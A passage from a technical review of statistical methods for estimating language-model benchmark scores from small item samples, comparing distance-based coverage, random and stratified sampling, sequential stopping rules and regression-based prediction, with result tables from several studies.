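Suppose 10,000 items form 200 tight groups of 50, with all items in a group within r of one another. The model gets half of each group right, so its full score is 50%. If a sample has one item from each group, every item in the dataset is within r of a sampled item. But someone who knows the scores can make the sample score 100% by picking an item the model gets right from every group, or 0% by picking one it gets wrong. Weighting the sampled items by cell size doesn't help, because all the cells are the same size.

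Real datasets are less tidy, but this is still easily possible with them. A sample of 280 items from MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions has about 43 items per cell. If a model is right on 30% of questions, with no pattern within the cells, the chance that a cell of that size has no right answers is about two in ten million. Replacing a sample item with another from the same cell can at most double the covering radius, by the triangle inequality. In high dimensions, where distances tend to be similar, the radius may barely change.

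A sample chosen using known scores can also look more accurate than it is. In *Power and Limits of Subset Selection in Statistical Estimation*, Barak-Pelleg and Berend (2026) study a teacher who knows the true average of a distribution and shows a student only k of n observations. For values on a continuous scale, and k well below the cube root of n, some choice of k observations almost always has an average within roughly k!/n^k of the true one. With n = 10,000 and k = 5, that is about 10^−18, while the average of all 10,000 observations is typically off by around one hundredth of the values' spread. Such a close match is possible because there are about n^k/k! subsets to choose from. A small set that reproduces one known model's full score to many decimal places may therefore do so only because it was picked from so many candidates, and it need not be any better than other sets for the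 next model.

The usual defence is to fix the sample before the scores exist. Equilbey's version of the radius theorem similarly lets the selection rule use the inputs, and the labels of items it has already chosen, but no other labels. An evaluator can meet an equivalent condition by publishing the selection code, embedding model and random seed before running the model being evaluated, so that anyone can regenerate the sample. This gives less protection if the person choosing the code already has scores from the model's predecessor, because successive models from one developer probably get many of the same items right.

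## What a random sample proves without any distance

An evaluator who draws the sample at random doesn't need to assume anything about how scores change with distance. For 200 random items, Hoeffding's inequality puts the full score within 9.6 percentage points of the sample score with 95% confidence. This holds for any inputs, number of dimensions or model, as long as the model doesn't change in response to the draw.

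### Sharper intervals

Hoeffding's inequality allows for any mixture of grades between 0 and 1, so its margin is usually wider than necessary. If every answer is either right or wrong, the evaluator can compute an exact interval from the binomial distribution. The method is the same as for the upper limit on the outlier share, but with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 160 right answers out of 200, the binomial interval runs from 0.74 to 0.85, while Hoeffding's runs from 0.70 to 0.90. If all 200 answers are right, the binomial interval starts at 0.98 and Hoeffding's at 0.90.

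Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sample score and n is the number of items in the sample. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many draws approximately follow a bell curve. With 200 right answers out of 200, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model were certain to get the whole dataset right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using such formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

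Evaluators rarely run the same item twice, and drawing without replacement narrows the interval further. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) restates a result by Serfling that implies

|sample score − full score| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) × (1 − (n − 1)/N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 items, the margin falls from 9.6 to 8.8 points. For 200 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032, it falls only to 9.5. For right-or-wrong answers, the exact interval comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which replaces the binomial when no item can appear twice.

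### One frozen sample, many models

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the 95% as the share of intervals that would contain the full score if the evaluator repeatedly drew random samples from one fixed set of outcomes. Once the evaluator has drawn a sample and run a model on it, that sample's interval either contains the model's full score or doesn't.

If the model's responses vary between attempts, the fixed set of outcomes includes the outcome of every planned attempt. Cheng and colleagues consider 880 coding tasks with five planned attempts each. One attempt per task would give the exact score if all five always had the same outcome, but the evaluator couldn't know that from those attempts alone. Their method therefore runs some tasks more than once and uses the differences in outcome to set the margin. With 1,100 attempts, its intervals were narrower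 on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

Evaluators often freeze one random sample and reuse it. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* uses the same items for every configuration to make the results comparable. Sharing items can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose two models each score about 0.8 and get different results on 20 of 200 shared items. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the difference between their scores is about 0.022, compared with 0.040 if each model had its own 200 items.

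The disadvantage of using one sample for all the models is that their errors are related. An unusually hard sample will probably lower every model's score, so if one model's interval is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. To be 95% confident that all K intervals are right at once, the evaluator can replace ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's formula with ln(2K/δ). With 200 items, this widens the margin from 9.6 points for one model to 12.9 for 20 models and 16.3 for 1,000. About 360 items would bring the margin for 20 models back to 9.6.

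Published intervals don't always make this adjustment. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which describes a reduced evaluation set, notes that its intervals hold for one comparison at a time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) makes ranking claims that hold for all models at once, however often the evaluator looks at the results. Its method determined whether each model was in the top three on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, using 6.2% of a full evaluation. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare many edited copies of a program with the original, using the same random order of tasks for all of them, and split the allowed error among the copies. Using predictions from earlier rounds, they decided every round of six recorded experiments after reading 19.4% of the results on average, and made no wrong decision.

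All these margins require that the models don't depend on the sample. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants of a model on the same 200 items, and the variants each have a full score of 0.70 and produce independent results. The best variant will typically score about 0.80 on the sample. The 16.3-point margin covers this gap of about 10 points if the developer fixed all the variants before the draw. It doesn't apply if the developer designs each new variant in response to earlier sample scores, because the variants then depend on the sample. Woodruff and Zhou point out that such feedback can undermine a random sample even when nobody intends to cheat. An evaluator can limit the problem by keeping the items secret and drawing a new sample from time to time.

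### How the two guarantees compare

| | Closeness, with the bound λr + α | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the model | Its score changes by at most λ per unit of distance | None, if the model doesn't depend on the draw |
| Assumption about the sample | None, since the evaluator measures r and α | Random selection |
| Holds for | The sample in hand, with certainty | At least 95% of possible samples |
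| Score | Cell-weighted | Unweighted |
| Many models | One bound for every model with this λ | A wider margin for a joint guarantee |
| Effect of four times as many items | Depends on the dimension | Halves the margin |

The distance bound, unlike the random margin, depends on the number of input dimensions. Suppose the inputs fill a line of length 1 evenly and λ is 1, so that the score may change completely from one end to the other. A sample of 200 evenly spaced items has a radius of 0.0025, which puts the full score within a quarter of a point of the sample's score, a much tighter margin than a random draw gives. In the ten-dimensional cube from earlier, 200 items leave a radius of at least 0.29, so the bound is at least 29 points. Quadrupling the sample halves the random margin in any dimension. It divides the radius by about four on a line and by two in a plane, but shrinks it by only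 about 13% in ten dimensions, so the random margin shrinks faster above two dimensions.

The distance bound applies to the sample in hand, but it is certain only if the assumed λ holds, which nobody can verify for a new model without running it on many inputs. The random-sampling guarantee covers possible samples and has a known failure rate instead of depending on λ.

Drawing random samples until one passes a closeness check weakens the guarantee that random sampling provides. If half of all random samples pass, the misleading 5% could all be among them, raising the chance of a misleading sample to 10%. If only one in ten passes, the chance could reach 50%. The real increase is probably much smaller, and closeness may even lower the chance, but showing that requires an assumption about the scores.

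### Drawing at random within clusters

Distance can make a random sample more accurate without having any part in the guarantee. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Group the dataset into clusters of similar inputs before running the model.
2. Draw items at random within each cluster, in proportion to its size.
3. Average the scores.

This is stratified sampling, and its benefit comes from splitting the variance. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses the same split to measure search quality:

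variance of one random draw = average variance within clusters + variance between cluster averages

Drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size removes the between-cluster part of the variance, because the mix of clusters no longer changes from sample to sample. Suppose a dataset has two equal clusters, and the model scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The full score is 0.5, and one plain random draw has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is within clusters and 0.16 is between them. With 200 plain draws, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035. With 100 draws from each cluster, it is √(0.09/200) = 0.021, which would take about 556 plain draws to match.

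Hoeffding's margin for the 200 clustered draws is still 9.6 points, however good the clusters are. If the model scores 0.5 in both clusters, there is no between-cluster variance to remove, and the standard error is again 0.035. So useless clusters do essentially no harm when the draws are proportional.

Other ways of dividing the draws can make the estimate less precise than plain random sampling. Suppose a dataset has two clusters, one holding 90% of the items, and the evaluator draws 100 items from each and weights the results by cluster size. If the model scores 0.5 in both, the standard error is 0.045, so the 200 runs are only about as precise as 122 plain random draws. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem in the testing of processor designs. For about half the programs, one way of grouping their segments led to wider margins of error than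 plain random sampling, while another grouping did much better.

The benefit of stratifying or clustering a sample varies widely across evaluations of AI models. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports a tenfold gain in precision on CIFAR-10 from stratified sampling and related methods, but only modest gains on a set of car photographs. The large gains depended on predicting the model's errors accurately. In *MINCE*, clusters of text embeddings brought no clear benefit. Over 100 draws per method, the average error on MMLU was 0.85 points for plain, stratified and clustered samples alike, and on GSM8K it ranged only from 1.48 to 1.59. These clusters probably barely tracked the score. The paper's explanation is that random samples of these sizes already vary little, but clusters that tracked the score would reduce the standard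 error by the same percentage at any sample size.

More clusters can capture more of the variance, but they make the remaining variance harder to measure. With 200 clusters and one draw from each, the evaluator can't measure how much scores vary within any cluster. Several identical results don't prove that a cluster is uniform, so *AMLworld-Compact* keeps a margin when the observed variance within a group is zero. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) gives narrower intervals than plain sampling, but guarantees them only for large samples and a fixed number of groups.

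Drawing from only a few clusters has the opposite effect and makes the score vary more. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each mathematics problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten versions from each of ten templates, the 100 problems were still random but were not independent draws from the dataset. The standard deviation was 9.2 points, and standard 95% intervals contained the full-dataset score only 51% of the time.

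### Choosing the next item and deciding when to stop

An evaluator who doesn't know how many items are needed may want to keep adding them until the interval is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. If the evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during sampling, the chance that at least one misses the full score is about 19%. The evaluator can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one contains the full score.

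Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, combine this idea with distance. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a few initial items.
2. Predict the score range of every other item from its nearest tested neighbour, and group the dataset by these predictions.
3. For each group, compute the average score and a margin that depends on the number of tested items and how much their scores vary.
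4. Add up the margins, weighted by group size, and stop if the total is small enough.
5. Otherwise, test another item from the group where it would reduce the total most, and return to step 2.

The method favours large groups with mixed results. It also needs more items for models that score near 0.5, where right-or-wrong results vary most.

Cer-Eval reports savings of 20% to 40% over running the whole dataset. For GPT-4o on MMLU and the mathematics set MATH, it saved 30% to 40% when the allowed error was 1.5 times the margin of error from a full run. (It estimates the average over a wider population of questions, so even a full run has a margin of error.) On AlpacaEval, which compares written responses, it saved 10%. A plain random sample would save more. The allowed error for MMLU was about 1.55 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of about 7,700 of the 14,042 questions is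 enough to guarantee that, a saving of 45%. The evaluator has to fix the sample size in advance, but can do so whenever the allowed error is known.

The theorem behind Cer-Eval also assumes fixed groups, but the practical method keeps redrawing them using the scores. A tested item is its own nearest neighbour, so any item that helps define the groups is put in the one that matches its score. This can make the groups look more uniform than they are. *CELEUS* (2026) demonstrates the problem on artificial data, where Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval's own tests found no misses in 20 repetitions of each simulated setting, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

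CELEUS avoids this problem by correcting for how it chooses items:

1. Predict the model's error on every item, for example with the help of a smaller model.
2. Give each untested item a probability of selection that is higher where the prediction seems unreliable, but never below a set minimum.
3. Draw an item and obtain its true error.
4. Estimate the average error over the dataset from the known errors, the predictions for the rest, and a correction.
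5. Update the interval, and stop if it is narrow enough.

The correction is

(true error − predicted error) / (N × probability of selection)

If an item had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, its prediction error counts 50 times, to make up for the draws that would have left it out. Averaged over all possible draws, the corrected estimate equals the true average, no matter how poor the predictions are.

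To build the interval, CELEUS tests every possible value of the average error with a series of imaginary bets, which are fair if the value is correct. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and fair bets have at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever raising it to 40, so CELEUS rules out any value whose bettor gets there. This uses half of the allowed 5%. The other half covers the difference between the dataset and the wider population of questions, which requires assuming that the dataset is itself a random draw from that population. The guarantee for the full score doesn't need this assumption, and both guarantees hold no matter when the evaluator stops.

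The table shows the median number of items needed for an interval 5 points wide (±2.5 points). The last row gives the number that Hoeffding's inequality requires if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting with uniform random draws | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without predictions | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
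| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| Plain random sample of fixed size | 2,952 | 2,952 | 2,952 |

CELEUS uses 54% to 62% fewer items than its uniform baseline, but its median number of items is higher than the fixed sample size on all three datasets. Much of the reported reduction therefore only makes up for the extra items needed to allow stopping at any time. The number of items also varies with the models used. In a separate comparison on MMLU, the average ranged from about 1,480 to 5,390 across six pairs of tested and smaller models.

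These savings are in labels, meaning correct answers or human judgments. In the experiments above, CELEUS chooses items using the tested model's outputs on the whole dataset, so it helps when grading is expensive but not when running the model is. The exception is a test on toxic text, where the choice depended only on a smaller model's outputs. In that test, CELEUS needed 529 items, compared with 745.5 for the baseline, although the researchers had picked one of its settings after seeing results on the same data.

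*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a method better suited to saving model runs. The method predicts the new model's results from those of earlier models, runs the new model only on the sampled questions, and applies the same kind of correction with a budget fixed in advance. However, Hsu and Shekhar found that uniform random sampling sometimes gave narrower intervals than rules that adapt to the results.

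### Sizing a sample from earlier models' results

MINCE keeps the sample random and uses the results of seven earlier models only to choose its size. At each size, it simulates 10,000 random samples, records the worst gap among the seven models in each, and takes the 95th percentile of those gaps. It then freezes one random sample of the first size at which this percentile falls by less than 1 point from the previous size.

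The next table compares the limits with two formulas that need no earlier results. The bell-curve column gives the 95% margin for a single model that is right half the time, and the last column gives Serfling's version of Hoeffding's margin. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions.

| Dataset | Sample size | Limit from MINCE | Bell curve | Serfling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 250 of 541 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
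| GSM8K | 400 of 1,319 | 4.1 points | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |
| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 2.3 points | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |

The simulation therefore adds little to the textbook formula on these datasets. Its results also barely depend on which models the evaluator uses. Using as few as three of the seven models never changed the chosen size for MMLU or GSM8K, and changed it by only 50 items in a few cases for IFEval.

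The stopping rule doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, because where it stops depends on the gap between successive sample sizes. MINCE increased the size in steps of 500 for MMLU and 50 for IFEval. If the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the rule would have stopped at about 200 items for MMLU with steps of 50, with a limit of around 6 points. An evaluator who needs a particular accuracy should set that accuracy as the target.

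The limit describes random samples of a given size for the seven models in the simulation. It doesn't show how close the frozen sample's score will be to the full score for a new model, although Serfling's margin applies to any model that doesn't depend on the draw. The frozen samples were within 2.62 points of the full score for all seven original models. For new models, the average gaps on MMLU and GSM8K were between 0.7 and 1.6 points, but a compressed version of Phi-4-mini scored 54.2% on the IFEval sample and 62.4% on the full dataset. This 8.2-point gap is well above both the simulated limit and Serfling's margin, though the margin applies only roughly to IFEval because the score counts instructions and a prompt can contain several. The same compressed model was within 1 point on MMLU and GSM8K, so small gaps on those two samples didn't predict a small gap on IFEval.

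## Experiments on whether close samples give close scores

A random sample has a known margin of error, so choosing a sample for closeness is worthwhile only if its score is usually nearer to the full score than a random sample's. The theoretical bounds are too loose to show whether it is. Researchers instead take models whose full results they already have and check how well the results on the sample alone reproduce the full ones. Some studies report the error in the score, and others report how well the sample ranks the models.

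### Selection from text alone

Yao and colleagues ran the largest test of selection by text similarity. They collected the results of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks covering tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. About 4% of the 1.1 million results were missing, and they filled these in with estimates.

Each method chose between 70 and 200 prompts. A model's estimated score on a benchmark is its unweighted average over the prompts chosen from that benchmark, and its overall score is the average over benchmarks. The errors are relative, so for a model with a full score of 0.60, an error of 0.05 means three percentage points. The per-capability error is the average error across the five areas.

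| Method | Overall error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts | Per-capability error, 80 prompts | Per-capability error, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.254 | 0.141 |
| Random choice | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.213 | 0.174 |
| Farthest-first (k-center) | 0.139 | 0.106 | 0.290 | 0.150 |

Facility location, which looks for a sample with something similar to every prompt, clearly beat random choice on both errors. The same embeddings helped other methods much less, including six that favour prompts whose embeddings span a large volume. At 80 prompts, all eight text-based alternatives to facility location had a higher per-capability error than random choice.

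One of the volume-based methods had the lowest overall error at 200 prompts, 0.048, but its per-capability error was 0.202, so its errors on different capabilities must have largely cancelled out. Its overall error at 160 prompts was 0.105, which suggests that the good result at 200 was mostly luck.

Yao and colleagues report only score errors for these samples, so the experiment doesn't show whether facility location also ranks models better than random choice does.

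### Why minimising the largest distance did worse than random choice

Farthest-first selection comes with a guarantee on the covering radius, but its overall error was higher than random selection's at both sizes. This is probably because it tends to pick isolated prompts, which then count toward the score as if they were typical.

Suppose a benchmark has 95 ordinary prompts and five odd ones, and a model gets 80% of the ordinary prompts right and 20% of the odd ones. Its score on the full benchmark is 77%. Two random prompts also give 77% on average. If farthest-first selection picks one ordinary prompt and one odd one, the expected score is 50%. When the same thing happens in many benchmarks, averaging over them doesn't cancel the errors, because they all have the same sign.

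In the table, farthest-first selection at 200 prompts had a lower per-capability error than random choice (0.150 against 0.174) but a higher overall error (0.106 against 0.079). Random errors in the five areas partly cancel in the overall score. Farthest-first selection's errors evidently cancelled less, possibly because its samples were too hard, or too easy, in most areas at once.

Cell weights would fix the invented example, since the odd prompt would count for only 5% of the score. The study tests farthest-first selection without them, which is the method's least favourable form, so its results don't show that a small covering radius is useless when the evaluator uses the right weights.

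### How much of the gain comes from closeness

Facility location had two advantages in this study that have little to do with how close its samples are. One is that the researchers used earlier models' scores to tune how many similarities it keeps.

The other advantage is that facility location treated prompts from different benchmarks as having no similarity, which stops the sample from concentrating on a few benchmarks. Without this separation, it still beat random choice at every size, so the separation can't explain the whole gain.

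However, the random baseline may have been weak. The overall score counts every benchmark equally, but the benchmarks range from 30 prompts (AIME 2024, a mathematics competition) to 14,042 (MMLU). The paper doesn't say how the random samples were drawn. If they were drawn uniformly from all the prompts, a sample of 80 would contain about 18 from MMLU and have a 4% chance of including any from AIME 2024. On average, it would include prompts from about 18 of the 35 benchmarks, and a sample of 200 would include prompts from about 25. Many of those benchmarks would have a single prompt in the sample, which would count as much as all the sampled MMLU prompts together.

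That would explain why the random error falls so little as the sample grows. Going from 80 to 200 prompts normally cuts chance error by more than a third, but here the overall error fell only from 0.084 to 0.079.

A fairer comparison would be with a random sample that takes the same number of prompts from every benchmark. The study doesn't include one, but its error can be estimated. For right-or-wrong grades and a model that averages 0.60, the normal approximation gives a relative error of at most about 0.074 at 80 prompts and 0.046 at 200. The errors for facility location were 0.050 and 0.053. So facility location probably has a real advantage with only two or three prompts per benchmark, and perhaps none with five or six.

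There were also few independent tests. The researchers split the 18 models into three groups of six and tested on each group in turn, but the sample hardly changed because the text embeddings were the same each time. If the 80 prompts were a lucky choice, all three tests would benefit. Facility location came first at nearly all of the 27 sample sizes, but samples of similar size probably share many prompts, so these aren't 27 independent results either.

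By contrast, text similarity did not clearly help in two studies from earlier sections. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that covers built from text embeddings gave less accurate scores than random samples of the same size, and *MINCE* found no clear benefit from drawing at random within text clusters. Both used far more items per benchmark than Yao and colleagues did, which is consistent with the idea that text similarity helps mainly when the sample includes only a handful of items per benchmark.

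### Text embeddings against earlier models' results

Embeddings built from earlier models' results worked less well than text embeddings when there were only 18 models, although in principle they should better show which prompts are interchangeable. Yao and colleagues ran facility location on embeddings from item response theory, and at 80 prompts the overall error was 0.141, almost three times the 0.050 they got with text embeddings. The per-capability errors were about equal at 200 prompts (0.107 and 0.113).

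The embeddings built from results were unstable. The researchers fitted them three times, using 12 of the 18 models each time, and checked whether the same pairs of prompts were similar in each fit. The rank correlation between fits ranged from 0.92 on the best benchmark to 0.30 on the worst, even though any two fits shared half their models. A sample chosen from such similarities depends heavily on which models were available.

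Models' results become more useful for choosing samples when many more of them are available. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used the scores of up to 5,451 models to choose whole subjects from MMLU's 57, instead of single prompts. They then predicted each new model's scores on the other subjects. Five subjects chosen by facility location explained 91.8% of the variation in those scores, compared with 89.3% for five random subjects. One subject explained 85.9% when chosen by facility location and 76.7% when chosen at random. Random subjects also predicted well because scores on different subjects are correlated.

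In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared the two kinds of embedding on 18 audio models, which take spoken input, using about 16,000 items from 40 tasks. Each task counts equally in the full score, and their random baseline draws about equally from every task, so it doesn't have the possible weakness of the random baseline above.

The other methods in the next table group the items into clusters, take the item nearest each cluster's centre, and weight it by the size of its cluster. Anchor Points clusters items by the results of 12 earlier models, and the combined version clusters them by text, sound and those results. The figures are correlations between sample scores and full scores across six models that weren't used to select the items.

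| Method | 10 items | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by task | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Text embeddings | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sound embeddings | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Anchor Points | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Combined | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Text embeddings gained almost nothing over this baseline. They were worse than random choice at 10 and 20 items, slightly better at 50, and worse again at 200. Anchor Points was much better at small sizes but was no longer ahead by 200. The combined method was best from 50 items upwards.

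For sound embeddings, doubling the sample from 10 items to 20 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.45. More items shouldn't make a method that works that much worse, so the 10 items were probably a lucky choice, and results from a single sample can be misleading.

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the sample scores and full scores follow a rising straight line. They don't measure score error, since lowering every model's sample score by the same amount leaves them unchanged. They also don't directly measure ranking, because two models with nearly equal scores can swap places with little effect on the correlation.

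### A random sample plus regression

All the methods so far estimate the full score by averaging over the sample, with or without weights. Another approach is to learn from earlier models how results on the sample relate to the full score. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. One of the best was also one of the simplest:

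1. Draw 50 items at random.
2. For every earlier model, look up its results on those 50 items and its full score.
3. Fit a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the full score from the 50 results.
4. Run the new model on the 50 items and put its results into the formula.

The next table gives the average error in percentage points. In the "similar" columns, the new models are drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones. In the "stronger" columns, the earlier models are the worst half of the pool and the new ones are the best 30%.

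| Method | Similar, 50 items | Similar, 200 items | Stronger, 50 items | Stronger, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, plus regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, cell-weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory combined with clusters | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
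| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, regression on a random sample cut the average error from 4.8 points to 2.9. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one lowered the error only to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters much more than choosing the items.

Of the methods in the table, Anchor Points tests closeness most directly, because it selects items by distance alone. At 50 items it was no better than a random sample, and at 200 its error was 50% larger than a random sample's. Unequal weights may be part of the reason, because they add noise. Items in the same cell may also differ in some consistent way, which would cause error that doesn't average out as the sample grows.

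This looks inconsistent with the audio study, where Anchor Points beat random choice up to 100 items, but that study measured correlation, which a consistent error in the scores wouldn't lower. The audio study also found that regression made random samples worse, reducing the correlation at 50 items from 0.86 to 0.79. The regression had only 12 earlier models to learn from, while Zhang and colleagues had at least 60 in the test on similar models.

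### Models stronger than any seen before

Regression fails on models that are better than the existing ones, which are the models evaluators most want to test. Its average error on these models rose to 13.6 points with a sample of 50 items, about three times the error of the plain average, and quadrupling the sample barely helped.

For example, suppose the earlier models' full scores average 0.40 and range from 0.30 to 0.50. Part of any difference on a small sample is luck, so the regression predicts only six extra points of full score for every ten extra points on the sample. A model that scores 0.80 on the sample then gets a prediction of 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64. If its full score is also 0.80, the prediction is 16 points too low, and adding items to the sample won't correct a formula fitted only to weaker models.

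The plain average of a random sample has no such problem. Its error was 4.6 points for the stronger models, practically the same as for similar ones, because it doesn't use the earlier models at all. Only one method did better on average, and it keeps the random sample's average as its starting point:

estimate = sample score + (average prediction over the dataset − average prediction over the sample)

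The prediction for each item comes from a regression on earlier models' results. Suppose the sample score is 0.70, and the predictions average 0.72 on the sample but 0.68 over the dataset. The sample then seems four points too easy, so the estimate is 0.66. *CELEUS* uses the same kind of correction, and here too, bad predictions mainly add noise if the random sample is large enough.

For stronger models, this method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The average improvement was about 13% with 50 items, but only about 2% with 200. Because the method needs earlier results on the whole dataset, adding a few more random items may well be an easier way to get the same accuracy.

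In Zhang and colleagues' results, random sampling with twice the data beat every other method for stronger models. The plain average over 100 random items was off by 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best alternative with 50 items. They write that the same holds for similar models, but their averages don't support this, since the error there was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.7 for the best method with 50.

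The study reports errors in scores, not in rankings, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models still came out in the right order.

### Choosing questions that predict instead of represent

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, reply that the choice of items does matter, provided the evaluator chooses them for the regression. They use a standard procedure from statistics, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance:

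1. For each question, measure how much a model's result on it reveals about the model's full score. This is the question's relevance.
2. Start the sample with the most relevant question.
3. For every other question, measure how much its results overlap with those of the questions already chosen. This is its redundancy.
4. Add the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sample is full.

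They then fit a regression that can also use pairs of questions, since getting both questions in a pair right may be more informative than the two results taken separately.

The procedure deliberately selects unrepresentative samples. It favours questions of medium difficulty, because a question that every earlier model got right, or every one got wrong, does not help distinguish better models from worse ones. A plain average over the selected questions could be far from the full score. The regression corrects for this by learning to predict the full score from the pattern of results on these questions.

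Bowyer and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, using 10% samples and 30 earlier models. The table gives the average score error in percentage points, with less weight on benchmarks where models' scores vary widely. It also gives the share of model pairs that the estimates put in the wrong order, calculated from the study's rank correlations (Kendall's τ).

| Method | Score error, similar models | Pairs in wrong order, similar | Score error, stronger models | Pairs in wrong order, stronger |
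|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and redundancy, regression with pairs | 1.5 | 8% | 10.5 | 24% |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, plus regression | 1.9 | 11% | 10.5 | 27% |
| Anchor Points, cell-weighted | 3.8 | 13% | 9.0 | 16% |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 12% | 3.1 | 12% |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 2.4 | 12% | 2.9 | 12% |

For similar models, the new method had the lowest score error and the best ranking. Part of this came from the regression rather than the choice of questions. With ordinary regression, the chosen questions had an error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the best of 10,000 random samples. When the regression included pairs, the errors were 1.5 and 1.9 points, so the chosen questions and the better regression seem to work best together.

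For stronger models the order reversed, as it had for Zhang and colleagues. The new method's score error rose to 10.5 points, and it put a quarter of the model pairs in the wrong order, about twice as many as a plain random average did. Anchor Points had nearly as large a score error but ordered the models considerably better.

The new method works much better on models from a new family than on models stronger than the earlier ones. When the researchers held out every model from one developer's family, such as Qwen or Llama, the method's error stayed at 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a random sample. Accuracy apparently depends on whether the earlier models cover the new one's range of scores. Bowyer and colleagues ensured this coverage in their main tests by picking earlier models from ten bands across the range, and they advise against using their samples for models far better or worse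 than the earlier ones.

The new method also lost its advantage when only 15 earlier models were available, which was too little data to tell which questions were informative. A method that spreads its questions across the whole benchmark then had lower score errors. For grades on a continuous scale, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference text, the new method was not consistently better than searching through random samples.

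A representative sample also did better when the measure being predicted differed from the one used to choose the sample. In one test, researchers chose coding problems using models' success rates on a single attempt, then used them to predict how often at least one of up to 64 attempts would succeed. Anchor Points with regression gave the best results for samples of 10% and 15%. A problem of medium difficulty for one attempt can be easy with 64, so problems picked for one purpose may be uninformative for the other. This is less of a risk for a sample that resembles the whole benchmark.

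### Distance and score error in the same samples

These comparisons don't show directly whether closer samples have smaller errors, because the methods differ in other ways too. In *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, Li and Xiong (2025) measured both distance and error for the same kinds of sample. They sampled 5% to 40% of MMLU's questions in three ways and computed the Wasserstein distance between the text embeddings of the sample and those of the full benchmark.

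The three ways of choosing a sample were random choice, clustering questions by earlier models' results, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing starts from a random sample and swaps one question at a time to reduce the score error for earlier models. It sometimes accepts a swap that increases the error, but less and less often as it goes on.

| Share of questions in the sample | 5% | 12% | 19% | 26% | 33% | 40% |
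|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.215 | 1.107 | 1.005 | 0.913 | 0.821 | 0.734 |
| Clustering | 1.215 | 1.116 | 1.033 | 0.949 | 0.868 | 0.790 |
| Annealing | 1.211 | 1.111 | 1.009 | 0.915 | 0.824 | 0.736 |
| Random, per question outside the sample | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

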